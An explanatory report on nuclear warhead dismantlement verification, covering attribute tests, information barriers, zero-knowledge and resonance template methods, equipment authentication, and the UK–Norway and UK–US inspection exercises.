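| 0.01 | One measurement | 2.3% | 21% | 2.3% |
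| 0.02 | One measurement | 16% | 82% | 16% |
| 0.01 | Second chance after a failure | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | Second chance after a failure | 2.5% | 23% | 29% |

With the smaller error, a second chance almost eliminates false accusations and helps a cheater only slightly. With the larger error, the fake passes more than a quarter of the time. Measuring for longer would reduce the random error slowly, because halving it takes about four times as many gamma rays.

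The host could also ask for a more generous limit. With a limit of 0.11 and the smaller error, a genuine pit would fail only about once in 740 measurements, but the fake would pass 16% of the time. The request could also give the inspectors a hint about the host's plutonium.

Repeated tests at a fixed limit reveal information too. If 23 of 1,000 measurements failed, an inspector who knew the standard error could calculate that the true ratio was about 0.08. A host would therefore need to restrict the number of measurements as well as the information each one releases.

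These calculations assume the true ratio is known, but in a real inspection only the host would know it. An inspector who saw a red light could not tell whether chance, a genuine pit close to the limit, or fraud had caused it. Norway and the United Kingdom saw interpreting results from an unknown object as the main remaining challenge.

### Why mass is harder to measure

The Trilateral Initiative chose three attributes for plutonium: its presence, its isotopic ratio and a minimum mass. The UK–Norway instrument tests only presence and isotopic ratio. In 2009, the team had also listed mass and the material's age as possible attributes, and expected hosts to declare lower limits instead of exact figures.

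Gamma rays are poorly suited to measuring mass because plutonium absorbs most of those it emits. According to Haugstad, the 375 keV gamma rays that escape come mainly from the outer 2 millimetres, and the 718 keV ones from the outer 5. A thin shell and a solid ball of the same size can therefore give similar readings. If the pit is bare and spherical, the gamma-ray count gives a good estimate of its outer radius, but its mass also depends on the shell's thickness.

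Neutrons pass through plutonium more easily than gamma rays do, so a neutron count can help determine the plutonium's mass. Nearly all the neutrons come from plutonium-240, so the count indicates the mass of that isotope, and the isotope ratio measured from gamma rays then gives the mass of plutonium-239. The Trilateral Initiative's mass test therefore also depended on the isotopic measurement. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States also considered combining neutron and gamma-ray counting in an instrument to test six attributes at Russia's Mayak store.

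Combining the two measurements is riskier for the host. Haugstad calculates that if the pit is a spherical shell, the two together reveal its radius and thickness, which are design information. The information barrier would then have more to protect, and its failure would do more damage.

Inspectors also need a figure to test against. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), the Norwegian institute NORSAR's account of the joint work, points out that the instrument cannot apply a mass threshold unless the host gives some indication of the mass. A low threshold would reveal little about the design but would let a cheating host pass the test with less plutonium. Haugstad suggested estimating the pit's outer radius and comparing it with rough limits based on the general physics of implosion. This would depend less on the host's word, though he proposed it only for a bare pit.

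Attribute measurements are generally less reliable when the inspector does not know the warhead's design, because a method that works well on samples of known shape may give misleading results on a warhead. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) surveyed gamma-ray and neutron methods for plutonium and uranium, assessing in particular whether each could correctly characterise an object whose arrangement the inspector did not fully know.

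### Why weapons-grade plutonium is not proof of a warhead

A nuclear-armed state may have weapons-grade plutonium in spare pits, stored metal and scrap, all of which can have the same isotopic ratio as the plutonium in a warhead. Melting pits into balls, as Russia wanted to do, would have destroyed their shape without changing the ratio. This uncertainty about the plutonium's origin did not matter for the Trilateral Initiative, but it would if inspectors needed to know that a particular warhead no longer existed.

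Without a minimum mass, a fake might also require little material. The samples at Dounreay weighed only hundreds of grams, so a host might need no more than that to get a green light. With a mass test, each fake would have to contain at least the agreed minimum, though a state with a large surplus could still make some.

The instrument also gives no information about the rest of the warhead. An object with no explosives or secondary can pass, and a genuine weapon whose only fissile material was uranium would fail. Testing for further attributes could prevent some of these errors, but each would require another measurement and another agreement about what the host may reveal.

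AWE observed in its study of verification methods that measurements might show that a container held a real warhead but not that the warhead came from the stockpile the state had promised to reduce. Inspectors would need records and other evidence from the wider agreement to establish its origin.

Attribute tests are still useful once inspectors have another reason to believe an object is genuine. They can repeat the test as the object moves through the plant and check that each container still holds plutonium of the declared grade. A red light would prompt an investigation, and a green light would add to the evidence from seals and cameras.

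### Comparing one warhead with another

A template method compares an object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. It can detect differences in shape as well as composition, so a lump of plutonium would not pass simply because it was the right grade. Choosing the reference is difficult because if the host supplies a fake, identical fakes will match it. Inspectors might take a reference warhead from a missile on active duty, but hosts are most reluctant to give this kind of access.

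Some recent template methods use a beam of neutrons. Different isotopes absorb neutrons at different energies, so the number that get through at each energy depends on the object's composition and thickness. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* proposes hiding the pit's shape with a mask that is thicker where the pit is thinner, so that the neutrons pass through the same total thickness everywhere. The host can also add a plate whose thickness and composition the inspector doesn't know, so that the inspector cannot work out the pit's isotopic composition.

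*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested this idea with simulations based on an existing experimental facility. A five-minute measurement could distinguish plutonium containing 93% plutonium-239 from plutonium containing 60%, and detect differences in shape of about 2 millimetres. The paper proposes moving the measurement point closer to the neutron source, doubling the current of the electron beam that produces the neutrons, and measuring for two hours. This would provide about 430 times as many neutrons and reduce the random error by a factor of about 20. The method recognises fakes much better than a test of isotopic ratio alone, but it requires an accelerator, while the UK–Norway instrument runs on batteries.

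Earlier versions of the neutron method recorded complete spectra, so the host would have to trust the equipment to protect them. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) report building a proof-of-concept circuit that counts only the neutrons in selected energy ranges. The circuit never collects a complete spectrum, whereas the UK–Norway instrument records a complete gamma-ray spectrum and then erases it.

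## How can both sides trust the same instrument?

An information barrier protects the host only if it discards what it measures, and it helps the inspector only if the green light depends on the object in the container. Neither side will take the other's word for this. The inspector fears a hidden switch that would let the host run the instrument normally during every test and then force a pass for a fake. For the host, the risk is a hidden channel that would send the inspector the complete gamma-ray spectrum.

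Authentication assures the inspectors that the instrument's results are accurate, and certification assures the host that the instrument is safe and won't reveal secrets. The UK Ministry of Defence wants both parties to confirm that all equipment meets an agreed specification, cannot acquire sensitive information and can perform only agreed tasks. Read literally, this would rule out the UK–Norway instrument, which has to acquire a secret spectrum before erasing it.

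### Why the last person to handle the device has the advantage

Testing an instrument on known samples will not expose a hidden switch, because the switch is designed to make the instrument pass such tests. Tolk gave the Norwegian study group this warning in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007), the year the joint project began. Information leaks can be just as hard to find. The host has to check for radio signals, stray signals on cables and even sound. An instrument that stops when it has counted enough gamma rays also leaks information, because a short measurement means a strong source.

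If the host keeps an instrument overnight after the inspectors have examined it and found nothing wrong, the host could add a switch before the next day's measurement, and the earlier examination would not reveal it. If the inspectors keep the instrument instead, they could add a memory chip or a transmitter. Whichever side is last alone with the instrument can undo the other side's checks, so each side wants to be that side or to have seals that would show any interference.

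When the host's need for secrecy conflicts with the inspectors' need to check the equipment, the host usually prevails. An instrument that has measured a warhead might retain some trace of the spectrum, so the host will not let it leave. The inspectors then lose their best check, which is to pick a device at random and take it apart in their own laboratory. Tolk notes that they can do this at any stage before a sensitive measurement but not afterwards, and recommends the best available seals for equipment that nobody can examine again.

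His other precautions start before the instrument is built. The parties should buy parts anonymously, so that no supplier knows which ones to alter, and buy enough processors from a single batch to last the whole inspection regime. Inspectors can then use X-rays or a microscope to compare parts with a trusted copy.

### What Norway and the United Kingdom tried

The Initiative's first answer was to design the instrument jointly. According to Cliff and colleagues, the Norwegian experts who reviewed Britain's earlier research noted that nuclear-weapon states tended to insist on making any instrument used on their warheads. Other states might then distrust the results even if the instrument worked. The Norwegians wanted non-nuclear-weapon states involved early, and preferred simple, familiar technology that an inspector could take apart completely.

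By 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom believed that designing an instrument jointly could help give both parties confidence in it, provided they agreed in detail on the data, analysis, hardware and software. But they had also learned that a general-purpose instrument might not suit a particular treaty. Authentication must prevent different kinds of cheating depending on who stores the instrument, who carries it and where it is used, and the parties settle those details only when they negotiate the inspection procedures.

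It also helped that the team used ordinary commercial parts, which are easier to examine than custom ones and cheap enough to make many copies practical. Cliff and colleagues thought the most workable solution to authentication was for the host to make the instruments and the inspectors to take a sample away, while the rest stay under seal. The host then knows that nobody has added a hidden channel to the ones it will use.

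Random selection protects the inspectors. Suppose the host builds ten copies of the instrument, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one copy, there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has rigged two or more, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them apart. This works only if they can recognise a rigged copy.

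The modular design applied the same principle to parts of an instrument. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. That exception is serious because the data processor controls which light comes on, which makes it an obvious place for a hidden switch.

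The team wrote two versions of the analysis software, which performed the same mathematical analysis, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. The first was in Ada, a high-level language that people can read fairly easily. A compiler turns Ada into the binary code that the processor runs, so an inspector who approves the Ada text must also trust that the compiler adds nothing. For this reason, Tolk wanted compilers to be bought anonymously. The second version was in assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions almost one by one. An inspector can check assembly more directly against the binary code, but the assembly version is longer and harder to follow. The 2015 account does not include the result of this comparison.

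The two governments also promised to publish detailed reports on the design, analyses and conclusions later that year, so that others could build on the work. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, as Norwegian scientists later did with the published algorithm. But it cannot show that a particular instrument matches the published design, so inspectors would still need the random checks and seals.

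Cliff and colleagues, who observed the project for VERTIC, objected in 2010 that the design neglected the link between the detector and the barrier. The detector always receives the complete signal, so someone could tap the link to read the spectrum, or send a false signal through it to get a green light for a fake. They were writing about the cobalt prototypes, but the plutonium version still had an external detector connected to the electronic unit, so the link could still be attacked.

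They also judged that neither this project nor the Trilateral Initiative had solved equipment authentication. In the 2009 exercise, participants only simulated it because it was too difficult to do for real. Norway and the United Kingdom did not claim to have solved it by 2015 either. They described authenticating equipment and then keeping it under a secure chain of custody as elaborate and time-consuming.

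### Cancelling the picture before anyone sees it

Some American researchers concluded that secret warhead data should never enter the electronics. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, doubted that anyone could prove an electronic barrier free of hidden functions. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, blamed the fear of leaks for keeping warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. That puts too much blame on technology, since the Trilateral Initiative failed mainly for political reasons. Still, no host has yet accepted an electronic barrier for routine inspections of its warheads.

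In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their proposal, the statement is that an object is identical to a reference warhead.

Neutrons pass through the object and strike a set of detectors behind it. Fewer get through where the object is thick or dense, so the detectors would record a shadow picture that reveals the design. To prevent this, the host privately exposes the detectors beforehand so that each starts with the count the reference warhead would block. If an empty beam would produce 1,200 counts and the reference warhead lets through 400 at some point, the host preloads that detector with 800. Where the warhead lets through 900, the host preloads 300. After a genuine warhead is inspected, both detectors show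 about 1,200, and the picture is flat. A fake that let 600 through at the first point would produce 1,400 there instead of 1,200.

Random variation could still have revealed the design. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance, a measure of random scatter, equals their average. If the host could preload exactly 800 counts every time, the final count would have a variance of only 400, and an inspector with enough measurements could work out how much of the total came from the preload. The preload therefore has to be a real exposure with its own scatter. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the variance of the total is 1,200 everywhere, regardless of the object's design.

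A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the complement of its fake. To stop this, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, have the host prepare one set of detectors for each object, including the reference, and let the inspector decide at random which set goes with which object. With one reference and one fake, the host's best plan is to prepare one genuine set and one false set. Half the time the inspector pairs them as the host hoped, and both pictures come out flat. The other half, both are wrong. If the host prepares new sets for each round and the inspector chooses afresh, the chance of surviving five rounds is

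(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

This assumes that a mismatch always shows. If a mismatched object passes with probability β, and there are n objects including the reference, the host's chance of escaping in one round is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With two objects and β = 0.1, this limit is 55% for a single round, and the host's chance of surviving five rounds rises to about 5%. With ten objects, the single-round limit is 19%, which the host reaches by making either one fake or nine. If it made five fakes, with five false sets to match, the chance that the inspector would pair them all as the host hoped would be only 1 in 252. A cautious host could also preload a picture between the true and false ones. Every mismatch would then be smaller, and the inspector would need more rounds to detect the cheating.

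A host that cheats also loses secrecy, because a mismatched picture shows real features of an object. This should deter fraud, but it makes mistakes dangerous for an honest host. If its staff prepared a set badly, the inspectors would see part of a genuine warhead's outline.

### Aluminium and steel at Princeton

The 2016 team tested the cancellation at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with detectors that have no electronics, so a switch would be much harder to hide in them than in a processor. Each detector was a glass tube of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets, heated above their normal boiling point but still liquid. When a fast neutron disturbs a droplet, the droplet turns into a visible bubble and stays that way, so bubbles accumulate throughout the measurement. Researchers count the bubbles from photographs, and can compress the gel to turn them back into droplets. The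 inspector can take some tubes home to test and choose others for a second exposure after the inspection.

The team used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, under an aluminium cover, to represent the parts of a warhead. They fired neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven detectors, repeated each measurement ten times and added the results, aiming for a total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They then calculated the probability that a genuine object would produce results at least as uneven by chance. For an object identical to the reference, the probability was 47%, which gave no cause for suspicion. It was less than one in a trillion for three of the fakes, one with the pattern swapped from left to right, one with a steel cube added and one with a steel cube removed.

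The fourth fake had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would have looked at least as uneven 1.3% of the time. An inspector who rejected results below 5% would have caught the fake, but one who rejected only results below 1%, to keep false alarms very rare, would have passed it. Philippe and colleagues recommended a tighter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

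The experiment supports the central idea, but only under easy conditions. The team used one neutron energy, viewed the objects from one direction and measured no nuclear material. They always preloaded the detectors with the complement of the reference, so they tested the cancellation but not the random choice. Errors in the host's original picture of the reference would carry over into every preload and could gradually leak information if inspectors examined many warheads. The host could reduce these errors by measuring the reference for longer beforehand.

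A cheat might also substitute a material that blocks these neutrons as well as plutonium does. Vavrek and colleagues, who were developing a rival method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), pointed out that a fast-neutron picture alone cannot distinguish one isotope from another. The Princeton team proposed repeating the measurement at other neutron energies, where weapons materials behave differently, but did not test this in the experiment.

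### Uranium and lead at MIT

The MIT method identifies isotopes by nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus absorbs gamma rays at a few precise energies and then emits gamma rays of its own. Each isotope has a different set of energies. The researchers send a beam covering a wide range of energies through the object, and the isotopes inside remove some of the gamma rays at theirs. The rest of the beam strikes a foil containing the same isotopes, and detectors count the gamma rays that the foil emits. More uranium in the object therefore means a weaker uranium signal from the foil. In simplified form,

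signal ∝ e^(−μD) × F(X)

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the object, X is its thickness in the foil, μ measures how strongly it absorbs at that energy, and F describes the foil's response. The host keeps X secret. An inspector who sees one signal cannot calculate D, but can compare the signal with one from a reference warhead measured with the same foil. Lead shielding stops the detectors from measuring the object directly.

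Vavrek and colleagues built substitute warheads from depleted uranium, with plastic in place of the explosives. In the fakes, they replaced some or all of the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They then measured, in standard errors, how far each object's uranium signal differed from that of its reference.

| Object | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
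| Thin fake, all lead | 7.9 |
| The same fake, measured again | 9.8 |
| Thick fake, all lead | 10.7 |
| Thick fake, half lead and half uranium | 4.6 |

With an alarm set at three standard errors, the method passed the genuine object and caught every fake. With the higher limit of five, which the team suggested for avoiding false accusations, the half-lead fake would have passed. The genuine object's score of 1.7 came mainly from changes in the beam between the two days. Longer measurements reduce random error but not this kind of drift, so a more precise version would need a steadier beam to avoid rejecting genuine warheads.

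Each object took about an hour, but real warheads are several times thicker and their fissile isotopes give weaker signals, so realistic designs would take up to thousands of times longer on the same equipment. The team estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times as strong and ten times as many detectors, could check a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes from each direction. The hardest plutonium design would take about five hours, although the paper's conclusion gives a figure of less than one hour.

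This method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspectors see a disguised spectrum rather than only a verdict. Uranium has several resonances, and each gives another equation, so an inspector might combine them and solve for D. As in the neutron-beam method, the host can add plates of unknown thickness, so that the inspector could learn only an upper limit for the warhead. The team also proposed simple circuits that would record one peak per isotope and discard everything else. The neutron-counting circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built in 2026 applies a similar idea. Inspectors would have to authenticate such a circuit too, but it has much less to examine than a computer running thousands of instructions.

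Macdonald and Kemp proposed a way to compare how much different methods reveal. They represent the inspector's knowledge as a probability for each possible design, and calculate how much closer a measurement brings these probabilities to the truth. On average, the inspector's gain has two parts. One depends only on how closely the results are related to the design, so the host can calculate it. The other comes from correcting the inspector's mistaken expectations, so it depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host has to guess. The host can therefore calculate the least an inspector will learn on average. A cautious host would care more about the most an inspector could learn, but there is no general upper limit.

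### Who vouches for the reference warhead?

All these comparisons depend on a genuine reference, which better detectors cannot supply. Template methods reduce the initialisation problem to establishing that a single object of each warhead type is genuine, but they do not solve it.

Both teams would take the reference warhead from a weapon on active duty. The MIT team imagined inspectors arriving unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and picking a warhead from one of its intercontinental missiles. The inspectors would then have to keep it under seal for as long as they needed it for comparison. The Princeton scheme makes this easier by letting the host prepare its detectors using other warheads, so the reference need not leave the inspectors' chain of custody for that step.

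New START's inspections of missile bases set a precedent for part of this, but inspectors could never choose a warhead and have it taken away for measurement. Vavrek and colleagues left the question open because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country stores and moves its weapons.

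## What happened when inspectors entered mock weapons plants?

Even when both sides trust an instrument, someone has to carry it past the host's guards, set it up beside the right container and make sure nobody swaps the container overnight. British and Norwegian scientists rehearsed this in Norway in December 2008 and June 2009. The host was helpful, and by the end the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed one bomb through the plant. For another exercise, in Britain in December 2010, the organisers told the host to put security first, and the inspectors left with little confidence in what they had learned.

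### Torland invites Luvania

The planners invented two countries. The Kingdom of Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, which were designed to be dropped from aircraft. It invited the Republic of Luvania, a non-nuclear-weapon state, to verify the dismantlement of one. Nobody wrote the actual treaty between them, the "Portland Pact". According to Cliff and colleagues, the planners gave both countries a history, an economy and security worries. They also made up a record of Torland's nuclear tests and some public information for both teams to read beforehand.

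Norway played Torland, a state with nuclear weapons, and Britain played Luvania, a state without them. Reversing the roles meant that the British experts had no plant to protect and the Norwegian hosts had no real weapon secrets to reveal. Each side also had to argue from the other's position. The planners disguised part of a Norwegian nuclear site as Torland's "Atomic Weapons Laboratory", using a layout that could have belonged to any country's weapons complex. The treaty accountable item was the Odin's pit, with a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. Dismantlement would be complete when the pit reached a monitored store.

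In December 2008 the Luvanian inspectors toured the buildings and negotiated a monitoring plan. They wanted two independent checks at every point, so that one could fail without breaking the chain of custody. They also brought up possible emergencies, such as a fire alarm that would force workers to rush the physics package into storage. Torland agreed to many requests only "in principle", which let it reconsider once it could see what they would reveal together.

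Torland refused to let Luvania's inspectors use the information barrier on the bomb outside its container. The inspectors argued that measuring it there would prove that the reading came from the bomb and not from something else in the container. The hosts suspected a ploy, and the inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted more time to look at the weapon's shape and casing. The British participants thought a real host would probably have refused too.

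The two sides agreed that Torland would supply all the equipment used in the secure area and that its staff would take every measurement while the inspectors watched. This gave Torland control over what anyone could learn about a container. Torland also warned that it would cancel the visit if any inspector failed to hand over a forbidden item.

The plan still left out many details. There was no time for another round of negotiation, so the planners filled the gaps by writing the minutes of an imaginary workshop. Many of the British players later admitted that they had not read the minutes, and some of the Norwegians found it hard to absorb a document they had not helped to write.

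### Following the bomb in June 2009

The dismantlement took several days. Each morning the two teams met in the Inspector Station, a building outside the secure area where the Luvanian inspectors could use their own computers and discuss their findings. Torland's guards then checked the inspectors' identities, took their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. The players only pretended to carry out the background checks and the change of clothing.

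Before dismantlement began, the inspectors swept and sealed the area. From then on, they checked everything that crossed its boundary, except the sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. They used the information barrier on the first container, which was supposed to hold the complete bomb, and got a green light.

Torland's workers took the bomb apart in stages, out of the inspectors' sight. After each stage, the inspectors checked the container that supposedly held the pit with the information barrier, and all the others with ordinary radiation detectors. A container could leave the area only if it showed no radioactivity. The barrier gave a green light in all four measurements. Each night the pit stayed in a store the inspectors had secured, and at the end they swept the dismantlement area again.

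The inspectors' methods all had practical weaknesses, according to the UK-Norway Initiative.

| Method | What it was for | What the players found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation sweeps | To show that no hidden material was in the area before or after the work | They took a great deal of time, and covered tools could have hidden a shielded container |
| Seals marked with glitter | To show that nobody had opened a container or an unused exit | Some peeled off painted walls, others were hard to photograph, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal |
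| Cameras | To show that nobody entered while the inspectors were away | The players only simulated them, and the host allowed them only where they would reveal nothing secret |
| Information barrier | To confirm the declared material in the weapon's container | It worked each time but could not identify the object as an Odin |
| Service records and a look at the casing | To connect the object with Torland's declaration | The host supplied the records and could have falsified them |

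The inspectors found that someone had disturbed some of the seals. According to Cliff and colleagues, the camera footage showed an employee who had not been told about the exercise pulling on a door. But the footage was imaginary, so the incident shows how a camera could help as a second check, not that a host would allow one to cover that door.

Torland had more trouble controlling the inspectors. It had too few staff to both escort them and help with the technical work, and its employees were unsure who was responsible for what. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some could take measurements unsupervised. The two governments mention this in their joint report, but Cliff and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which misunderstandings led the hosts to let the inspectors take all the measurements, although the agreed plan gave this task to Torland's staff.

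Torland nevertheless concluded that it had protected its national security and met its non-proliferation obligations. A cobalt source has no secret design, so the mistake did no harm in Norway. In a real plant, an inspector left alone with a neutron detector could have used it on the container holding the pit and collected data that the information barrier was meant to hide.

The relationship between the teams also changed. At first Torland was under pressure to accommodate the inspectors because it had invited them and success depended on its cooperation. By June the Luvanians felt that the world would judge whether they could carry out the plan they had demanded. They kept asking for more than the plan allowed, and the hosts became firmer, but the two teams still grew friendlier during the week. The UK-Norway Initiative reported the same tendency in real inspections and thought it could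 help build trust, as long as the inspectors kept their professional distance.

The inspectors later thought they had rushed. They would have preferred to study the area first, work out how a host might cheat, and then choose where to put seals and detectors. Drawings of the building would not have been enough, because they lacked the three-dimensional detail needed to find every possible route out.

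### How much did their confidence mean?

Luvania's inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the objects declared as the Odin weapon had moved through the declared process. Their confidence applied only to the chain of custody. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged that none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin.

Cliff and colleagues called the information barrier indispensable to verification but were guarded about whether the weapon was genuine. They wrote that inspectors were much less likely to be able to settle that question with a device that could detect only the presence of the declared material, and contrasted it with the Trilateral Initiative's prototype, which tested three attributes. Their caution seems right, because a fake with the right source would have passed every time, although four green lights could help show that the container still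 held the same kind of source.

The claim about the chain of custody also needs qualification, because nobody in Torland tried to cheat. The inspectors in Norway reached the correct conclusion, but this does not show that their seals and sweeps would have detected a deception. In Field Test 34, by contrast, the American organisers planted deceptions, so they could compare what the inspectors believed with what had happened.

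The organisers left cheating out because they wanted to find out which procedures were workable, and a contest might have led both teams to conceal their mistakes. As a result, the exercise could not be used to estimate how often inspectors would detect a diversion. The two governments themselves wanted a way to measure confidence so that countries could discuss how much a treaty required.

### A host that put security first

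The Norwegian site was not a high-security facility, so the players could only pretend to follow many of the restrictions of a real weapons plant. In December 2010 they moved to a site run by AWE, whose security and facility staff set up a low-security building with the kinds of controls found at a weapons complex. The building had no part in dismantlement. Britain now played Torland, and Norway played Luvania. Some of the Norwegian inspectors had experience of chemical weapons inspections or nuclear safeguards, and others had been hosts in the earlier exercises.

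The planners told the British team to put security first, act as though it had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering help. They expected this to make the exercise more confrontational and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. The exercise covered only a first visit to a storage and receipt building, where Luvania's team was to learn about the process and plan its future inspections.

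On the first day the Norwegians arrived with draft procedures, a safety plan and an outline of their report. They expected a full briefing, building plans and access to every relevant area, and they wanted to confirm the site's location by satellite navigation. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, Torland replied that it could not release maps or plans because the layout of the buildings helped protect them. Even its own staff could not take satellite readings on the site. It also refused to describe the vehicles that moved weapons, give their timetable or say where it stored weapons long term.

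The inspectors wanted to see and count all ten Odin bombs. They also asked for the container's dimensions and construction, because its walls would affect any radiation measurement. Torland declared the Odin "a plutonium-based atomic bomb" and would reveal nothing more about its design. It also treated the container's construction as a security matter, and worried that even a background radiation reading might reveal something about its operations.

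The Norwegians also thought the building was the long-term store, but Torland used it only to show inspectors a weapon that had just arrived. Torland limited each visit to 75 minutes and four people, citing explosives and radiation rules. It agreed to two visits, which allowed at most ten person-hours in total. The inspectors assumed the 75 minutes began when they reached the room containing the weapon, but the hosts started counting when the inspectors entered the building. Changing into protective clothing therefore took up a significant part of each visit.

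Inside, the inspectors had to stay on marked walkways, away from the walls and the container. They were still able to test a method for choosing seals at random. They picked one set from a selection the host provided, to take away and destroy in testing, and another to use on the container. The host carried the second set in a clear plastic bag while the inspectors watched. Torland's staff applied the seals, and one inspector could then approach to check them. But both sides lost sight of the seals at times on the way, so the inspectors could not be sure that the seals on the container were the ones they had chosen.

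The inspectors left with a general idea of the building but could not identify the routes by which someone might remove fissile material. They also did not know enough about the room and the container to judge whether the host could defeat the seals or fool a radiation detector. In their first report, Norway and the United Kingdom said that the inspectors had met the visit's objectives, although with low confidence in the results. In 2015 the two governments acknowledged that the team had not developed a suitable inspection strategy.

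The planners had partly built this result into the exercise, so it is not evidence of how often a real host would behave this way. It does not isolate the effect of cooperation either, because the 2010 exercise also took place in a different country, under stricter security and with players in different roles. But the restrictions were realistic. Plant reports that some Norwegian participants saw the exercise as a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems their British colleagues described were real.

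Inspectors cannot always tell whether a restriction is genuine. Torland limited the visits partly because small groups were easier to control. Cliff and colleagues had already warned that a cynical host might use safety rules to keep inspectors away from sensitive areas. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that a cooperative host helped, but that only clear procedures agreed in advance could protect an inspection if either side's attitude changed.

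They also thought that hosts could safely reveal some classified information. Details of a building's security, for example, would not help anyone make a bomb, and the host could change its precautions after sharing them. Sharing such information could have solved some of the inspectors' problems in 2010, but before the first visit, a plant might have to change its normal procedures, and the country's safety and security regulators would have to approve the changes.

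### Students test trust and confidence

After the exercises, the two governments did not know what inspectors meant by "high confidence" or how much of it would be enough. They asked King's College London to help study the question. The researchers defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a belief about the other side's motives and intentions. A government may be confident that its inspectors would notice cheating even if it deeply distrusts the other side, and it may trust the other side even if it has little chance of detecting a violation.

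According to Plant, the study ran from 2013 to 2015 and used facilities connected with the JEEP II research reactor at Kjeller in Norway. By April 2015 the organisers had held six exercises with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. This variety was useful because, as delegates at a 2011 workshop on the Initiative had pointed out, people from different cultures and backgrounds might produce different results.

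The students attended lectures on warhead verification and then a briefing on the treaty, the rules of access and their rights as inspectors or hosts. The organisers gave them this detail so that confusion about the exercise would not affect the results. During the inspections, the researchers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust, and observed how these influenced the students' final assessment. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and direct observation, and asked for the students' opinions before the exercise ended.

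The paper that Norway and the United Kingdom presented to the NPT review conference that April contains no findings from the student study, because King's was still analysing the data and was due to publish the results itself. The paper does report that, across the Initiative's exercises, inspectors' confidence tended to rise when they kept the treaty accountable item isolated, understood how the plant worked and had an active, helpful host, and fell when the host's information was vague or inconsistent.

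The two governments warned that familiarity could lead inspectors to mistake their trust in the host for confidence in the evidence. This may have happened in 2009, when Luvania's inspectors listed Torland's "exemplary" cooperation among their reasons for high confidence, alongside the seals and the four green lights. A host with something to hide would also have reason to cooperate. Cooperation supports confidence only when it lets inspectors check more, such as by giving them access to another room or a record they can compare with a measurement.

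### Real fissile material in a mock weapon

Britain and the United States could run more realistic exercises because they are allowed to share nuclear secrets with each other. If a method of protecting information failed, only people authorised by both governments would see the information. Their joint report, published by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, describes four exercises between 2002 and 2011.

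Britain and the United States, though close allies, treated visitors differently in the first two exercises, at Burghfield in 2002 and Pantex in 2006. Carefully briefed staff at Burghfield answered the inspectors' questions in their own words, while staff at Pantex gave answers that the plant had written and checked in advance. The visitors to Pantex at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees. Burghfield's approach inspired more confidence but made it more likely that someone would reveal a secret.

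The two governments also concluded from the Pantex exercise that the access given to Britain's inspectors would not have been possible at an unclassified level. Inspectors from a non-nuclear-weapon state would therefore have seen less, even with a willing host.

In September 2008 the two countries used Burghfield again, to follow two types of warhead, one based on uranium and the other on plutonium. They had no working information barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, did its job by hand. Participants also stepped out of their roles at times to agree on assumptions where the exercise would otherwise have stopped.

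The largest joint exercise ended at Burghfield in November 2011. Over the previous 18 months, the teams had played two nuclear-armed countries negotiating an agreement and worked out procedures for custody and measurement. They then used a working nuclear facility to dismantle a detailed mock weapon that contained real fissile material and harmless substitutes for the high explosives.

Workers took the device apart inside what the teams called a "Room-within-a-Room", a work area enclosed by panels designed to show tampering. Inspectors also used cameras, seals, identifying marks and radiation detectors at the exits. This addressed a weakness of the Norwegian exercise, where inspectors had tried to secure a whole building whose walls and doors were not designed for seals. The new enclosure, which inspectors had helped to plan, was smaller and had fewer possible ways out to check.

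In the two countries' simplest model of dismantlement, a container holding both fissile material and explosives would go in, and two containers would come out. Inspectors could check that one held fissile material and no explosives, and that the other held explosives. This would be stronger evidence of dismantlement than a test for plutonium alone. In their wider measurement programme, however, the two countries had found no single technique that could confirm every property a host might declare. A combination of techniques could confirm more of these properties, but might also reveal more about the weapon.

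Unlike the players in Norway, the British and American teams tried out procedures for authenticating equipment. They found that authentication conflicted with the host's certification, even between such close allies.

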